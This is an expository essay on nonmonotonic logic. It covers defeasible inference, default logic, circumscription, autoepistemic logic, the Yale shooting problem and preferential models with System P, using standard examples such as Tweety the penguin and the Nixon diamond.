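# Nonmonotonic logic: conclusions that new evidence can withdraw, and what they leave unstated

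## Inference whose conclusions can be withdrawn

Nonmonotonic logic is the branch of formal logic that deals with inferences a reasoner may have to withdraw after learning more. People make such inferences every day. A doctor, for example, diagnoses a patient from the symptoms and changes the diagnosis when a blood test comes in. Philosophers call this reasoning *defeasible*, a term H. L. A. Hart brought into the philosophy of law in the 1940s. An agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail to be one because of an exceptional circumstance. Artificial intelligence researchers arrived at the same idea around 1980 without knowing the philosophers' work, as the philosopher John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning*. They wanted programs that could plan, and plans depend on assumptions that nobody can prove. A plan to cross a dark room and press the light switch,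 for example, works only if the switch will still be in the same place a few seconds later.

The standard example concerns a bird called Tweety. A reasoner believes that birds normally fly and that penguins are birds that do not. She learns that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies. Then she learns that Tweety is a penguin and concludes that Tweety does not fly. As the computer scientists Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor point out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, she has given up a conclusion but has no reason to give up anything she started from, including her beliefs that birds normally fly and that Tweety is a bird.

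### Monotony, and the step that breaks it

In deductive logic, adding premises never forces a conclusion to be withdrawn. Logicians call this property *monotony*. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows when any set of premises Σ′ is added to Σ. In symbols, if Σ ⊢ φ then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ. As Morgan (2000) explains in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, the name comes from mathematics. A function is (weakly) monotonic if its value never falls as its argument rises, and in deductive logic the set of conclusions never shrinks as the set of premises grows.

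An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all its premises are true. Adding a premise can only rule out some situations, so the conclusion is still true in any that are left.

The step from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies" does not meet that standard. In some situations where birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, Tweety is a penguin or has a broken wing. The reasoner disregarded those situations when she concluded that Tweety flies. Learning that Tweety is a penguin rules out every situation except some of those she disregarded, so her conclusion loses its support. The example's other inference, from "Tweety is a penguin" and "every penguin is a bird" to "Tweety is a bird", holds whatever else she learns.

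Changing the rule about birds to "all birds fly" would make the inference deductively valid, but the new rule is false, and a reasoner who accepts it while also believing that some penguin cannot fly contradicts herself. The alternative is to write the exceptions into the rule, as in "all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, birds with broken wings, and so on". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* considers this remedy for scientific laws and finds it impractical, partly because each law would become unwieldy to state, and partly because many of the exceptions are ones that nobody has yet met or could imagine. Even a complete list would not help much, since the reasoner would have to establish that Tweety falls under none of the exceptions before she could conclude that Tweety flies.

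Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar point early on. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he considered a machine that must not cross the road if a car is coming. A designer cannot require it to prove first that no car is coming, because there will usually be no such proof. Minsky also objected that logical systems are monotonic. Each added axiom yields more theorems and removes none, so a designer has no direct way to add information about which conclusions the system should *not* draw.

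Conclusions can also change more than once. In Morgan's example, Sarah dislikes crowds and is deciding whether to go to the shopping mall. It is ten o'clock on a Wednesday morning, when most adults are at work and most children at school, so she concludes that the mall will not be crowded. But it is also the day of the month when pensioners get 25% off, so she concludes that it will be crowded. The health department, however, has just warned pensioners to avoid crowds because of a flu epidemic, so she returns to her first conclusion. She changes her conclusion twice without rejecting any of her earlier premises. Morgan considers this pattern typical of common sense but argues that it does not require a special logic.

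### Four notions

The sign |~ distinguishes this kind of inference from deductive inference, which is written ⊢. "A |~ B" means that B may be concluded from A, subject to withdrawal. Kraus and colleagues read it as "if A, normally B". Thus *bird* |~ *flies* holds, but *bird and penguin* |~ *flies* does not, which is a minimal example of the failure of monotony. Only facts about the particular case appear to the left of the sign. The reasoner's general knowledge about birds is left unstated, though it determines which conclusions may be drawn from those facts. Since monotony fails, logicians must decide which weaker rules should govern |~, and much of the later theory concerns one set of them, known as System P.

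A *default* is a rule that holds normally but allows exceptions, such as "birds fly". This rule is weaker than "all birds fly". The linguistic philosophers Nicholas Asher and Francis Pelletier defend an influential account on which it also differs from "most birds fly", because "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird unable to fly. Whether defaults are fundamentally statements about frequencies is therefore disputed.

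A reasoner's *belief set* is everything she accepts, together with all the logical consequences of what she accepts. If she accepts that Tweety is a bird and that every bird has feathers, then "Tweety has feathers" belongs to her belief set even if she has never thought about it. This is an idealization, since no one has drawn every consequence of what they believe.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another: P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* (Kyburg, 2013) gives the example of a medical test. In a pool of patients, 60% carry a virus, and the test is positive for 90% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. Out of a thousand patients, 540 carriers and 80 non-carriers will test positive, so the probability that a patient is a carrier, given a positive test, is 540/620, or about 0.87.

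New information can lower a conditional probability much as it can overturn a default conclusion. Suppose the patient takes a second test, which has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, and the result is negative. Of the 540 carriers and 80 non-carriers who tested positive the first time, 54 carriers and 64 non-carriers will test negative the second time. The probability that this patient is a carrier therefore drops to 54/118, or about 0.46.

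Yet nobody has had to withdraw a claim. "The probability of infection given one positive test is 0.87" remains true after the second test, alongside "the probability given one positive and one negative test is 0.46". Both figures follow deductively from the same assumptions about the patients and the tests. But a doctor who had said "this patient is a carrier" after the first test, without giving a probability, would have to withdraw the statement.

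### Where the uncertainty sits

The doctor's two ways of speaking differ in where the uncertainty lies. Kyburg observes that uncertainty can attach to an argument's premises, to its conclusion, or to the procedure that leads from one to the other.

A premise can be about uncertainty without being uncertain itself. Most people have little or no doubt that "the probability of heads on a toss of this coin is about one half" is true. The statement "This coin will land heads" is as doubtful as a statement can be, though it doesn't mention uncertainty. An *uncertainty premise* is a premise that states how uncertain something is, as the first example does.

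When a premise states an uncertainty, the conclusion can state one too. Kyburg supposes that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.2 and 0.3, and that the ground will be wet if it rains. It follows that the probability of wet ground is at least 0.2. The premises set no upper limit below 1, because the ground may get wet in some other way. This conclusion is *qualified*, meaning that it gives a probability for wet ground but leaves open whether the ground will be wet. The inference is as secure as any in mathematics, because the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

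Suppose that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95, and that rain would ruin a picnic planned for that day. A reasoner might conclude that the picnic will probably be a disaster. She might also conclude, as people do, that it *will* be a disaster, and start making other plans. This second conclusion is *categorical*, meaning that it is not qualified by a figure or by "probably". The uncertainty is now in the inference, since the picnic could succeed even if both premises are true. Kyburg takes the contrast between these two forms of argument from the philosopher Carl Hempel and, in the second form, writes the 0.95 beside the line between premises and conclusion to show that it applies to the inference.

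The argument about Tweety matches the second form in its step and its conclusion. Its premises could be true and its conclusion false, and the conclusion, "Tweety flies", is categorical. But it has no uncertainty premise, so nothing in it corresponds to the 0.95. The reasoner has not stated what share of birds fly, how often she would be wrong if she always argued this way, or how much her errors would matter.

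A conclusion can be both categorical and uncertain, because "uncertain" has two uses. In one, a statement is uncertain if the reasoner gives it less than full belief. In the other, it is uncertain if she may have to withdraw it, even if she now accepts it without reserve. On Kyburg's account, someone who accepts that the picnic will be a disaster takes no alternative seriously in the present context and on the present evidence, and is unwilling to bet against the disaster. A new weather report may change the evidence, and she then has to argue the matter again.

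A reasoner who has concluded that Tweety flies can reason from that as she would from any other fact. Tweety flies, and whatever flies will escape from a pen without a roof, so the pen needs a roof. If she later withdraws "Tweety flies", she also loses her reason for the roof. Had she concluded only that Tweety *probably* flies, she would have to carry the "probably" into every later step, and she would need a way to work out how strong it still was at the end.

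Unlike the evidence about Tweety, some new evidence removes the reason for a conclusion without supporting its opposite. In one of Pollock's examples, an observer concludes that a wall is grey because it looks grey. He then learns that the light is dim and that a white wall would look grey in it too. He no longer has a reason to think the wall is grey, but the dim light gives him no reason to think it is any other colour, so he should simply stop believing that it is grey.

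### New information and further thought

In the cases so far, new information (a species, a test result, a weather report) led to the withdrawal of a conclusion. People also withdraw conclusions without new information. Suppose that a reasoner accepts four statements: Tweety is a bird, Tweety belongs to the species *Aptenodytes forsteri*, every member of that species is a penguin, and penguins do not fly. She concludes from the first that Tweety flies. A minute later she puts the other three together and withdraws that conclusion, although her premises have not changed.

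Pollock calls reasoning *synchronically* defeasible when new information can overturn a conclusion, and *diachronically* defeasible when further reasoning from the same information can do so. Human reasoning is both. More time to think can help a reasoner who has overlooked some of her information, but not one who has never heard of penguins. Sarah's case is an example of the first kind if a friend tells her about the discount and the epidemic, and of the second in Morgan's telling, where she recalls things she already knew.

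Only the synchronic kind violates monotony, which relates sets of premises to the conclusions that follow from them. In the diachronic case, the premises never change. "Tweety flies" did not follow, all things considered, from the four statements on the sheet; the reasoner had not yet got far enough to see that. Pollock distinguishes what is *justified*, given the reasoning done so far, from what is *warranted*, which is what would stand after all possible reasoning from the same information. Nonmonotonic logics mostly describe what is warranted. Actual reasoners have to act on what is justified, because reasoning has no natural end and they cannot postpone decisions indefinitely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) notes that most research has gone into the synchronic kind, so people often treat the study of defeasible reasoning and nonmonotonic logic as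 one field.

### Dropping the "probably"

A reasoner who knows that Tweety is a bird, and that some birds do not fly, could conclude only that Tweety probably flies. This is safer, because if she states the evidence it rests on, she does not have to retract it when she learns that Tweety is a penguin. What justifies her in concluding instead that Tweety flies, without the "probably"?

One answer is that the reasoner may conclude that Tweety flies because nothing she knows counts against it, and she may assume things are as usual until something does. Another is that Tweety flies in all the most normal situations that fit what she knows, and only those situations matter. On Kyburg's view, her evidence must make the conclusion probable enough for her to accept the risk of error, and she should be able to say how probable it is. Others who use probability take the default itself to mean that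 the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is arbitrarily close to 1. Belief revision theorists let her conclude whatever she would believe after consistently revising her existing beliefs to include the news that Tweety is a bird.

Others reject the question. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap holds, as the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman seems to, that nothing entitles her to drop the "probably", and that a flat conclusion is at best shorthand for a statement of probability. Morgan holds that she draws her conclusions by ordinary logic from a simplified mental model of the world, and that what changes when she hears about the penguin is the model.

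## Default rules and minimal models: concluding what nothing contradicts

Around 1980, the founders of nonmonotonic logic held that a reasoner may conclude that the bird Tweety flies because nothing she knows contradicts it. She doesn't need to know what share of birds fly. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave the pattern of this reasoning as "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume...". More exactly, she may conclude one thing because she has failed to deduce another from what she knows.

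Programmers had used the idea before logicians studied it. Sandewall (2008), in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, recalls that in 1967 he added an operator called "unless" to a programming language. It replaced "not" for exceptions that one can usually ignore, such as the ceiling falling down. Nonmonotonic reasoning became a research topic of its own in 1980, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a special issue to it.

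John McCarthy, a contributor to that issue, argued that probabilities could not serve the same purpose. His example in *Circumscription* is the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle might suggest walking upstream to a bridge. If told the puzzle mentions no bridge, he can answer that it doesn't rule one out. He can then propose a helicopter, or object that the boat may leak. Ordinary solvers assume that there is no bridge and that the boat works.

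McCarthy thinks it makes little sense to assign a probability to the imaginary situation as a whole, and therefore little sense to ask how probable a bridge is in it. He also observes that people think of the normal case before bridges and sea monsters occur to them, so they have not yet set out the possibilities that would need probabilities. This is a plausible account of how people form a picture of a situation, but it does not show that they are right to rely on it. McCarthy notes that a puzzle, by convention, contains nothing beyond what its text and common sense require, so a solver can infer that there is no bridge. In his view, someone who met these six people at a real river should treat the same conclusion as a conjecture.

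### The closed-world assumption

A flight timetable is a simple example of this pattern. A travel agent looks for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none, and tells the client that there isn't one. The timetable has no entry for flights that don't exist, so the agent assumes that it lists every flight and concludes that any flight it omits doesn't exist. This is the *closed-world assumption*, which Reiter introduced to describe how databases handle negative information.

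Let W be the set of recorded facts, and call a sentence *atomic* if it simply applies a predicate to named things, as in "Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to New York". The assumption adds to W the negation of every atomic sentence that does not follow from it:

CWA(W) = W ∪ {¬a : a is atomic and W ⊬ a}

If the airline later adds the flight to the database, the agent can no longer conclude that no such flight exists, so the inference is nonmonotonic.

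The assumption is practical because, as Reiter notes, negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones. Nobody could list every route that Air Canada does not fly direct, such as Vancouver to Moscow or Toronto to Bombay. But Reiter adds that the assumption presumes perfect knowledge of the subject. If the people who compiled the database did not know whether Air Canada flies from Vancouver to Chicago, they would leave that route out, and the agent would conclude that no such flight exists.

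Partial information can also cause a contradiction. Suppose the database records only that the airline flies to Chicago or Boston. Neither "it flies to Chicago" nor "it flies to Boston" follows from this, so the closed-world assumption adds the negations of both, which together contradict the recorded fact. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) use an example of this form in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* to show that the assumption is often too strong.

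### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a more general logic, whose conclusions he regarded as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn. Its basic element is a rule with three parts, A : B / C. A is the *prerequisite*, B the *justification* and C the *conclusion*. A reasoner who accepts A may conclude C, provided that B is consistent with what she accepts. "Justification" is a slightly misleading name, since B need not be a reason for C. It is only something that she must not have ruled out. The rule that birds fly becomes

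bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

or "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that x flies, conclude that x flies".

It is not enough for B to be consistent with the facts she starts from, because the conclusion of one default may rule out the justification of another. B must be consistent with everything she ends up accepting. But what she ends up accepting depends on which defaults she applies, so the definition threatens to be circular. Reiter's solution is to guess the final set of conclusions and then check the guess. Let W be the facts and D the defaults. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

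1. contains W;
2. contains all its own logical consequences; and
3. contains C whenever D includes a default A : B / C such that A is in Γ(S) and ¬B is not in S.

A set E is an *extension* if Γ(E) = E. The reasoner uses her guess, E, to decide which defaults she may apply, then derives everything that follows from the facts and those defaults. If the result is exactly E, her guess is an extension.

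Suppose that the only fact is that Tweety is a bird, and that the only default is the one about flying. There are three guesses worth checking:

- She guesses "Tweety is a bird" and its logical consequences. Since this guess does not contain "Tweety does not fly", the default applies and adds "Tweety flies". She gets back more than she guessed, so the guess is not an extension.
- She guesses "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety does not fly". Now the default does not apply. But nothing else supports "Tweety does not fly", so she gets back only "Tweety is a bird". This guess fails because it includes a belief that has no basis.
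- She guesses "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety flies". The default applies, and she gets back exactly what she guessed. This is the only extension.

Now she learns that Tweety is a penguin, and she knows that no penguin flies. "Tweety does not fly" follows from these facts by deduction, so every extension must contain it. A guess that also included "Tweety flies" would be contradictory. It would fail the check, because it contains "Tweety does not fly", so the default would not apply and she would get back a smaller, consistent set. The guess that leaves out "Tweety flies" passes. The theory again has one extension, but in it Tweety does not fly. She keeps her default about birds, but it no longer applies to Tweety.

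### Several extensions, or none

The penguin example has a single extension because "no penguin flies" is one of the facts. Two defaults can also conflict when no fact decides between them. In the best-known example, called the *Nixon diamond* after the shape of its diagram, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. If the reasoner applies the Quaker default first, she concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican default. If she applies the Republican default first, she concludes the opposite, which blocks the Quaker default. Each result passes Reiter's check, so there are two extensions.

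A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one extension, and a *skeptical* reasoner accepts only what belongs to all of them. "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" are both credulous conclusions, and neither is a skeptical one. Since credulous conclusions can contradict each other, they are best understood as positions that a reasonable person might hold, and someone who has to act can choose among them on other grounds. Skeptical conclusions are safer to believe, but they have a formal defect in that adding one of them to the facts can remove another.

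Reiter changed his view of multiple extensions. In 1978 he had called a default theory unacceptable if its conclusions depended on the order in which they were derived. In his later logic he allowed several extensions, and held that a reasoner picks one and reasons within it until new information forces her to switch. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, object that this is impractical because no procedure isolates a single extension, and they define inference skeptically instead.

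Even a skeptical conclusion may be poorly supported. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both doves and hawks are normally politically active. Then "Nixon is politically active" belongs to every extension, but for a different, incompatible reason in each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Horty would accept such *floating conclusions* when they are valuable compared with the harm of being wrong, and avoid them when an error would be serious. Following that advice requires knowing how harmful an error would be, and a default theory does not contain that information.

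A default theory can also have no extension. Consider the rule "if it is consistent to suppose that Tweety does not fly, conclude that Tweety flies", with no other rules or facts. If a guess leaves out "Tweety flies", the rule applies and adds it. If a guess includes "Tweety flies", the rule does not apply, and nothing else supports that conclusion. Either way, the reasoner does not get back what she guessed.

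This cannot happen if every default is *normal*, meaning that its justification is the same as its conclusion, as in the rule about birds. A reasoner with normal defaults can build an extension by applying them one at a time, skipping any whose conclusion she has already ruled out, and every extension results from applying them in some order. But some useful defaults are not normal. McCarthy considers the rule that if a train may be on the tracks, it is unsafe to cross them. Someone who hopes to catch that train should take the bridge over the tracks, but she should not conclude that the train is already there, because she would then think she was too late and give up.

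### Circumscription

McCarthy's own method, *circumscription*, adds no new kind of rule to ordinary logic. It adds a premise that certain things are as rare as the facts allow. In the version that became standard for defaults, "birds normally fly" becomes "every bird that is not abnormal flies":

∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x))

By itself this does not imply that Tweety flies, because Tweety may be abnormal. Let A(ab, flies) stand for everything the reasoner knows, including this sentence. Circumscribing abnormality gives

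A(ab, flies) ∧ ¬∃p ∃z [A(p, z) ∧ p < ab]

where p < ab means that everything with property p is abnormal, but some abnormal things lack p. In words, the known facts are true, and they could not still be true if some of the abnormal things were normal and no others became abnormal, even if different things flew.

We can state the same idea in terms of *models*, which are possible states of affairs in which all the known facts are true. A model is *minimal* if changing only which things are abnormal and which fly cannot produce another model with some of its abnormalities removed and none added. The reasoner concludes whatever is true in all minimal models. If she knows only that Tweety is a bird, nothing is abnormal in the minimal models, so she concludes that Tweety flies. If she learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, Tweety is abnormal in every model, and she can no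 longer conclude that Tweety flies. She can still conclude that another bird, Polly, flies if she knows that Polly is not a penguin.

The formula lets the set of flying things vary along with the set of abnormal ones. Brewka and colleagues explain that minimising abnormality alone would not be enough. Suppose a model has Tweety as abnormal and not flying. If the set of flying things were fixed, Tweety could not be made normal, so this model would count as minimal and "Tweety flies" would not follow.

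Circumscription also avoids the contradiction about Chicago and Boston. If the reasoner minimises the airline's destinations, it flies to Chicago in some minimal models and to Boston in others. She concludes that it flies to exactly one of them. That still goes beyond the record, which allows for both.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Robert Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, treated nonmonotonic logic as a model of how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs. His version is called *autoepistemic logic*. In his example, a man believes that if he had an older brother, he would know about it. He has no such belief, so he concludes that he has no older brother. With B for "I believe that", his premise is

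¬B brother → ¬brother

As in default logic, one guesses a complete set of beliefs and checks it. The set must contain exactly what follows from the initial premises together with true reports of what the set does and doesn't contain. Suppose the man's only premise is the one above. If we guess that he believes he has an older brother, he can report this belief, but the premise and the report don't imply that he has one, so the guess fails. The only guess that passes is that he has no such belief. He can then report that he lacks it, and his premise implies that he has no older brother.

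The last step is ordinary deduction, and his premise, unlike "birds fly", need not have exceptions. He may still have to withdraw his conclusion, because it depends on a report about his current beliefs. If his mother tells him that he has an older brother, the report is no longer true. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Reiter also formalised statements of this kind, after first translating defaults into them. The translation replaces "birds normally fly", which is about birds, with "a bird flies unless I have information to the contrary", which depends on what the speaker knows.

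In Moore's example, the man states that his information about brothers is complete. The travel agent relies on a similar premise, that the timetable would list any direct flight, but does not state it.

### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers expected these logics to solve the *frame problem*, the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged. Painting a box does not move it, and neither does switching on a light. Stating every such fact separately would take a huge number of axioms. A single default, that facts normally persist from one situation to the next, seemed able to replace them.

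Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tested this on a small example. McDermott had helped to design one of the logics they tested. A man, called Fred in later accounts, is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots Fred. There are four axioms:

1. Fred is alive in the initial situation.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots Fred with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and this is an abnormality, because his being alive does not persist.
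4. Any fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event in that situation.

Everyone expects Fred to die. But when Hanks and McDermott minimised abnormality, they found two minimal models.

| | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
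| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality | Fred does not stay alive through the shot | The gun does not stay loaded through the wait |

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. No axiom says that waiting unloads guns, but this model is formally as good as the expected one. The gun is loaded before the wait in every model. If it is still loaded afterwards, axiom 3 makes the shot an abnormality. If it is not, axiom 4 makes the wait an abnormality. Every model therefore contains at least one abnormality. The expected and unwanted models each contain exactly one, and neither can lose it without gaining another, so the reasoner can conclude only that Fred is alive or dead after the shot.

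Hanks and McDermott obtained the same result in Reiter's logic, where the example has two extensions, and in McDermott's logic. The conflict in the example is between applications of one default at different times, rather than between two obviously competing rules as in the Nixon diamond, and people have no doubt about which outcome is right.

Hanks and McDermott preferred the expected model because it assumes normality in chronological order, so that abnormalities occur as late as possible. None of the three logics could express this preference. Other researchers soon developed versions that could, but Hanks and McDermott thought this helped little. In their view, the preference for late abnormalities is the real theory of the reasoning and needs its own justification, while the logic is only a way of writing it down.

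They also concluded that the logics were inherently incapable of representing such reasoning, which was too strong. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz points out that they had not tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem, which does not mention abnormality. Under this default, something that has a property before an action keeps it afterwards if that is consistent to suppose. Programmers later combined this default with one-way rules for the effects of actions. If axiom 3 is an ordinary implication, a reasoner can also use it backwards and conclude from Fred's survival that the gun was not loaded, which is how the unwanted model arises. A one-way rule lets the reasoner conclude that Fred is dead if the gun was loaded, but does not allow the backward inference. By 2001 a program that used a version of Reiter's default was checking whether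 the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed.

### What these logics leave unstated

A conclusion in any of these logics is only as reliable as the information behind it. McCarthy says that circumscription gives a correct result only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account, but the formula does not record whether this has been done. Two people with the same facts will both conclude that the boat is usable, even if one has searched carefully for faults and the other has not looked. McCarthy suggests that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan. How long it should look depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do.

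The basic logics also do not settle which default should win when two conflict. If the rule about penguins is itself a default ("penguins normally do not fly"), Reiter's logic gives two extensions, and Tweety flies in one of them. People think the penguin rule should win because it is more specific, and *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) formalized that preference. Specificity does not settle the Nixon case, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Later systems let the user rank the defaults, for example by the reliability of their sources or, in law, by putting later statutes above earlier ones.

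Even when all defaults are ranked by strength, people can disagree about what follows from them. Suppose that Ann works for a certain firm, and that there are three defaults, from weakest to strongest: the firm's employees normally live in the suburbs, the firm's employees normally do not own cars, and people in the suburbs normally own cars. One method always applies the strongest default available at each step. The third default is not available until we conclude that Ann lives in the suburbs, so the method starts with the second and concludes that she has no car. It then applies the first and concludes that she lives in the suburbs, but the earlier conclusion that she has no car now blocks the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the computer scientists Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter reject this method in such cases and would conclude that Ann lives in the suburbs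 and owns a car. Others consider the set of rules incoherent.

A ranking also does not give the strength of any default. A rule that fails once in a thousand cases has the same form as one that fails once in three, and their conclusions are equally categorical. In the shooting example, Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Yet the persistence default applies to a wait of several years just as it does to a wait of one minute, because it contains no information about how long guns stay loaded.

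## Concluding what holds in the most normal cases

A reasoner who uses circumscription considers only models with as little abnormality as the facts allow. In 1987 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham generalised this idea. He supposed that a reasoner regards some possible situations as more normal than others and may conclude B from A if B is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true.

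Kraus and colleagues built a general theory on this view in 1990. They observed that researchers had until then described nonmonotonic reasoning almost entirely by its lack of monotonicity, and they wanted to find the rules it follows.

On this view the reasoner compares only situations in which A is true, which matters when A is unusual. Since birds are normally not penguins, a bird normally either is not a penguin or flies, but it does not follow that penguins normally fly. To judge whether they do, the reasoner has to find the most normal situations that include a penguin. Kraus and colleagues point out that circumscription turns the statement about birds and the statement about penguins into logically equivalent formulas, so its users have to distinguish them by hand, by giving some abnormalities priority over others.

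### Preferential models and System P

A *preferential model* consists of

- a set of *states*;
- a function that assigns a possible world to each state, and so settles which sentences are true in it; and
- a relation ≺, where s ≺ t means that s is more normal than t. No state is more normal than itself, and if s ≺ t and t ≺ u, then s ≺ u.

Some pairs of states may not be comparable. A state is *minimal* for A if A is true in it and in no more normal state. A |~ B holds in the model if B is true in every state that is minimal for A. The model must also meet one condition, called *smoothness*. If A is true in a state that is not minimal for A, some more normal state must be minimal for A. Every model with finitely many states meets this condition.

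A small model for Tweety has three states. In the most normal state, Tweety is a bird that flies and is not a penguin. In the next, Tweety is a penguin that does not fly, and in the least normal, a penguin that does. A reasoner who knows only that Tweety is a bird considers the most normal state and concludes that Tweety flies. When she learns that Tweety is a penguin, she rules out that state. The second state is now the most normal one left, so she concludes that Tweety does not fly.

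System P has six rules. The examples about the horse race and the party come from Kraus and colleagues.

- **Reflexivity:** A |~ A. If it is raining, conclude that it is raining.
- **Left Logical Equivalence:** if A and B are logically equivalent and A |~ C, then B |~ C. Whatever one may conclude from "Ann and Bob are coming", one may also conclude from "Bob and Ann are coming".
- **Right Weakening:** if B logically implies C and A |~ B, then A |~ C. If guests normally bring bread and wine, they normally bring wine.
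- **Cut:** if A |~ B and A ∧ B |~ C, then A |~ C. We expect rain tonight, and if it rains, the horse Fireball should win tomorrow. So we expect Fireball to win.
- **Cautious Monotony:** if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A ∧ B |~ C. We expect rain tonight, and we expect Fireball to win. So we should still expect Fireball to win after learning that it did rain.
- **Or:** if A |~ C and B |~ C, then A ∨ B |~ C. If John comes, the party will normally be great, and the same goes for Cathy. So if we hear that at least one of them is coming, we should expect a great party.

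A seventh rule, **And**, follows from these in four steps: if A |~ B and A |~ C, then A |~ B ∧ C.

1. Cautious Monotony gives A ∧ B |~ C.
2. A ∧ B ∧ C logically implies B ∧ C, so A ∧ B ∧ C |~ B ∧ C, by Reflexivity and Right Weakening.
3. Cut, applied to these two results, gives A ∧ B |~ B ∧ C.
4. Cut, applied to that and A |~ B, gives A |~ B ∧ C.

Someone who expects rain and expects Fireball to win may therefore expect both. Critics object that small risks of error add up when conclusions are combined.

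Cut resembles ordinary chaining, in which A |~ B and B |~ C give A |~ C. But with chaining, a reasoner who accepts "penguins are birds" and "birds fly" would conclude "penguins fly". Cut gives that conclusion only if she also accepts that something that is both a penguin and a bird normally flies, which she does not. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that Cut makes a conclusion as secure as the assumptions behind it, and that some people may reject it for that reason. They add that both Cut and Cautious Monotony fail if A |~ B means only that the probability of B given A exceeds some fixed level below 1.

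Kraus and colleagues also consider an objection to Or. Suppose that A |~ C means "if A is all I know, I may conclude C". If I know that the back door is locked, someone has presumably checked it, and the same is true if I know that it is unlocked. But I always know that it is one or the other, and this is no reason to think that anyone has checked. They answer that the premises should then include the words "I know that". I can know that the door is either locked or unlocked without knowing which, so Or does not apply.

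### What the representation theorem establishes

Kraus and colleagues proved that a relation |~ satisfies all the rules of System P if and only if some preferential model defines it.

One half of the proof shows that each rule holds in the models. For Cautious Monotony, suppose that B and C are true in every state that is minimal for A, and let s be any state that is minimal for A ∧ B. If s were not minimal for A, then by smoothness some more normal state t would be. B would be true in t, so t would satisfy A ∧ B and s would not be minimal for A ∧ B, which is a contradiction. So s is minimal for A, and C is true in it. The other half, which is harder, starts from any relation that obeys the rules and constructs a model for it.

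The theorem shows that anyone who obeys System P reasons as if she were ordering situations by normality, and that no further rule of the same kind holds in all such orderings. It does not show that situations really have an order of normality. Kraus and colleagues say that the rules are their main interest and that the models are a technical tool for studying them, not a justification.

Default logic breaks one of these rules even when every default is normal in Reiter's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the logician David Makinson with two defaults, which we can put in terms of a meeting:

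1. Assume that the meeting is in the library.
2. If the meeting is in the library or the hall, assume that it is not in the library.

Suppose the reasoner has no other information. She cannot use the second default at first, because she has no reason to accept "the library or the hall". She applies the first default and concludes that the meeting is in the library. She can then infer that the meeting is in the library or the hall, but the second default is now blocked, because its conclusion contradicts what she accepts. There is one extension, and it contains both "the library" and "the library or the hall".

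Now a colleague tells her that the meeting is in the library or the hall. She already believed this, so by Cautious Monotony she should still conclude that it is in the library. But she can now apply the second default first, which blocks the first and gives a second extension, in which the meeting is in the hall. A skeptical reasoner therefore stops concluding that the meeting is in the library after hearing something she already believed.

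A defender of default logic could reply that her situation has changed, since "the library or the hall" used to depend on her belief about the library and now has independent support. The two defaults are also contradictory in System P if we read both as statements with |~. The first gives "the library or the hall" as a normal conclusion, so by Cautious Monotony a meeting in one of those two places is normally in the library, which contradicts the second. The example therefore shows that Reiter's defaults are not statements about what is normal in this sense, but it does not show that they are unreasonable.

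### Specificity and irrelevance

System P settles a conflict that Reiter's logic leaves open, between the defaults "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly". Its Cautious Monotony rule lets a reasoner infer "something that is both a penguin and a bird does not fly" from "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". The more specific default takes precedence without the reasoner having to rank the two. She can also derive that birds are normally not penguins, without counting either. When neither default is more specific, as with Nixon, she can't conclude whether he is a pacifist.

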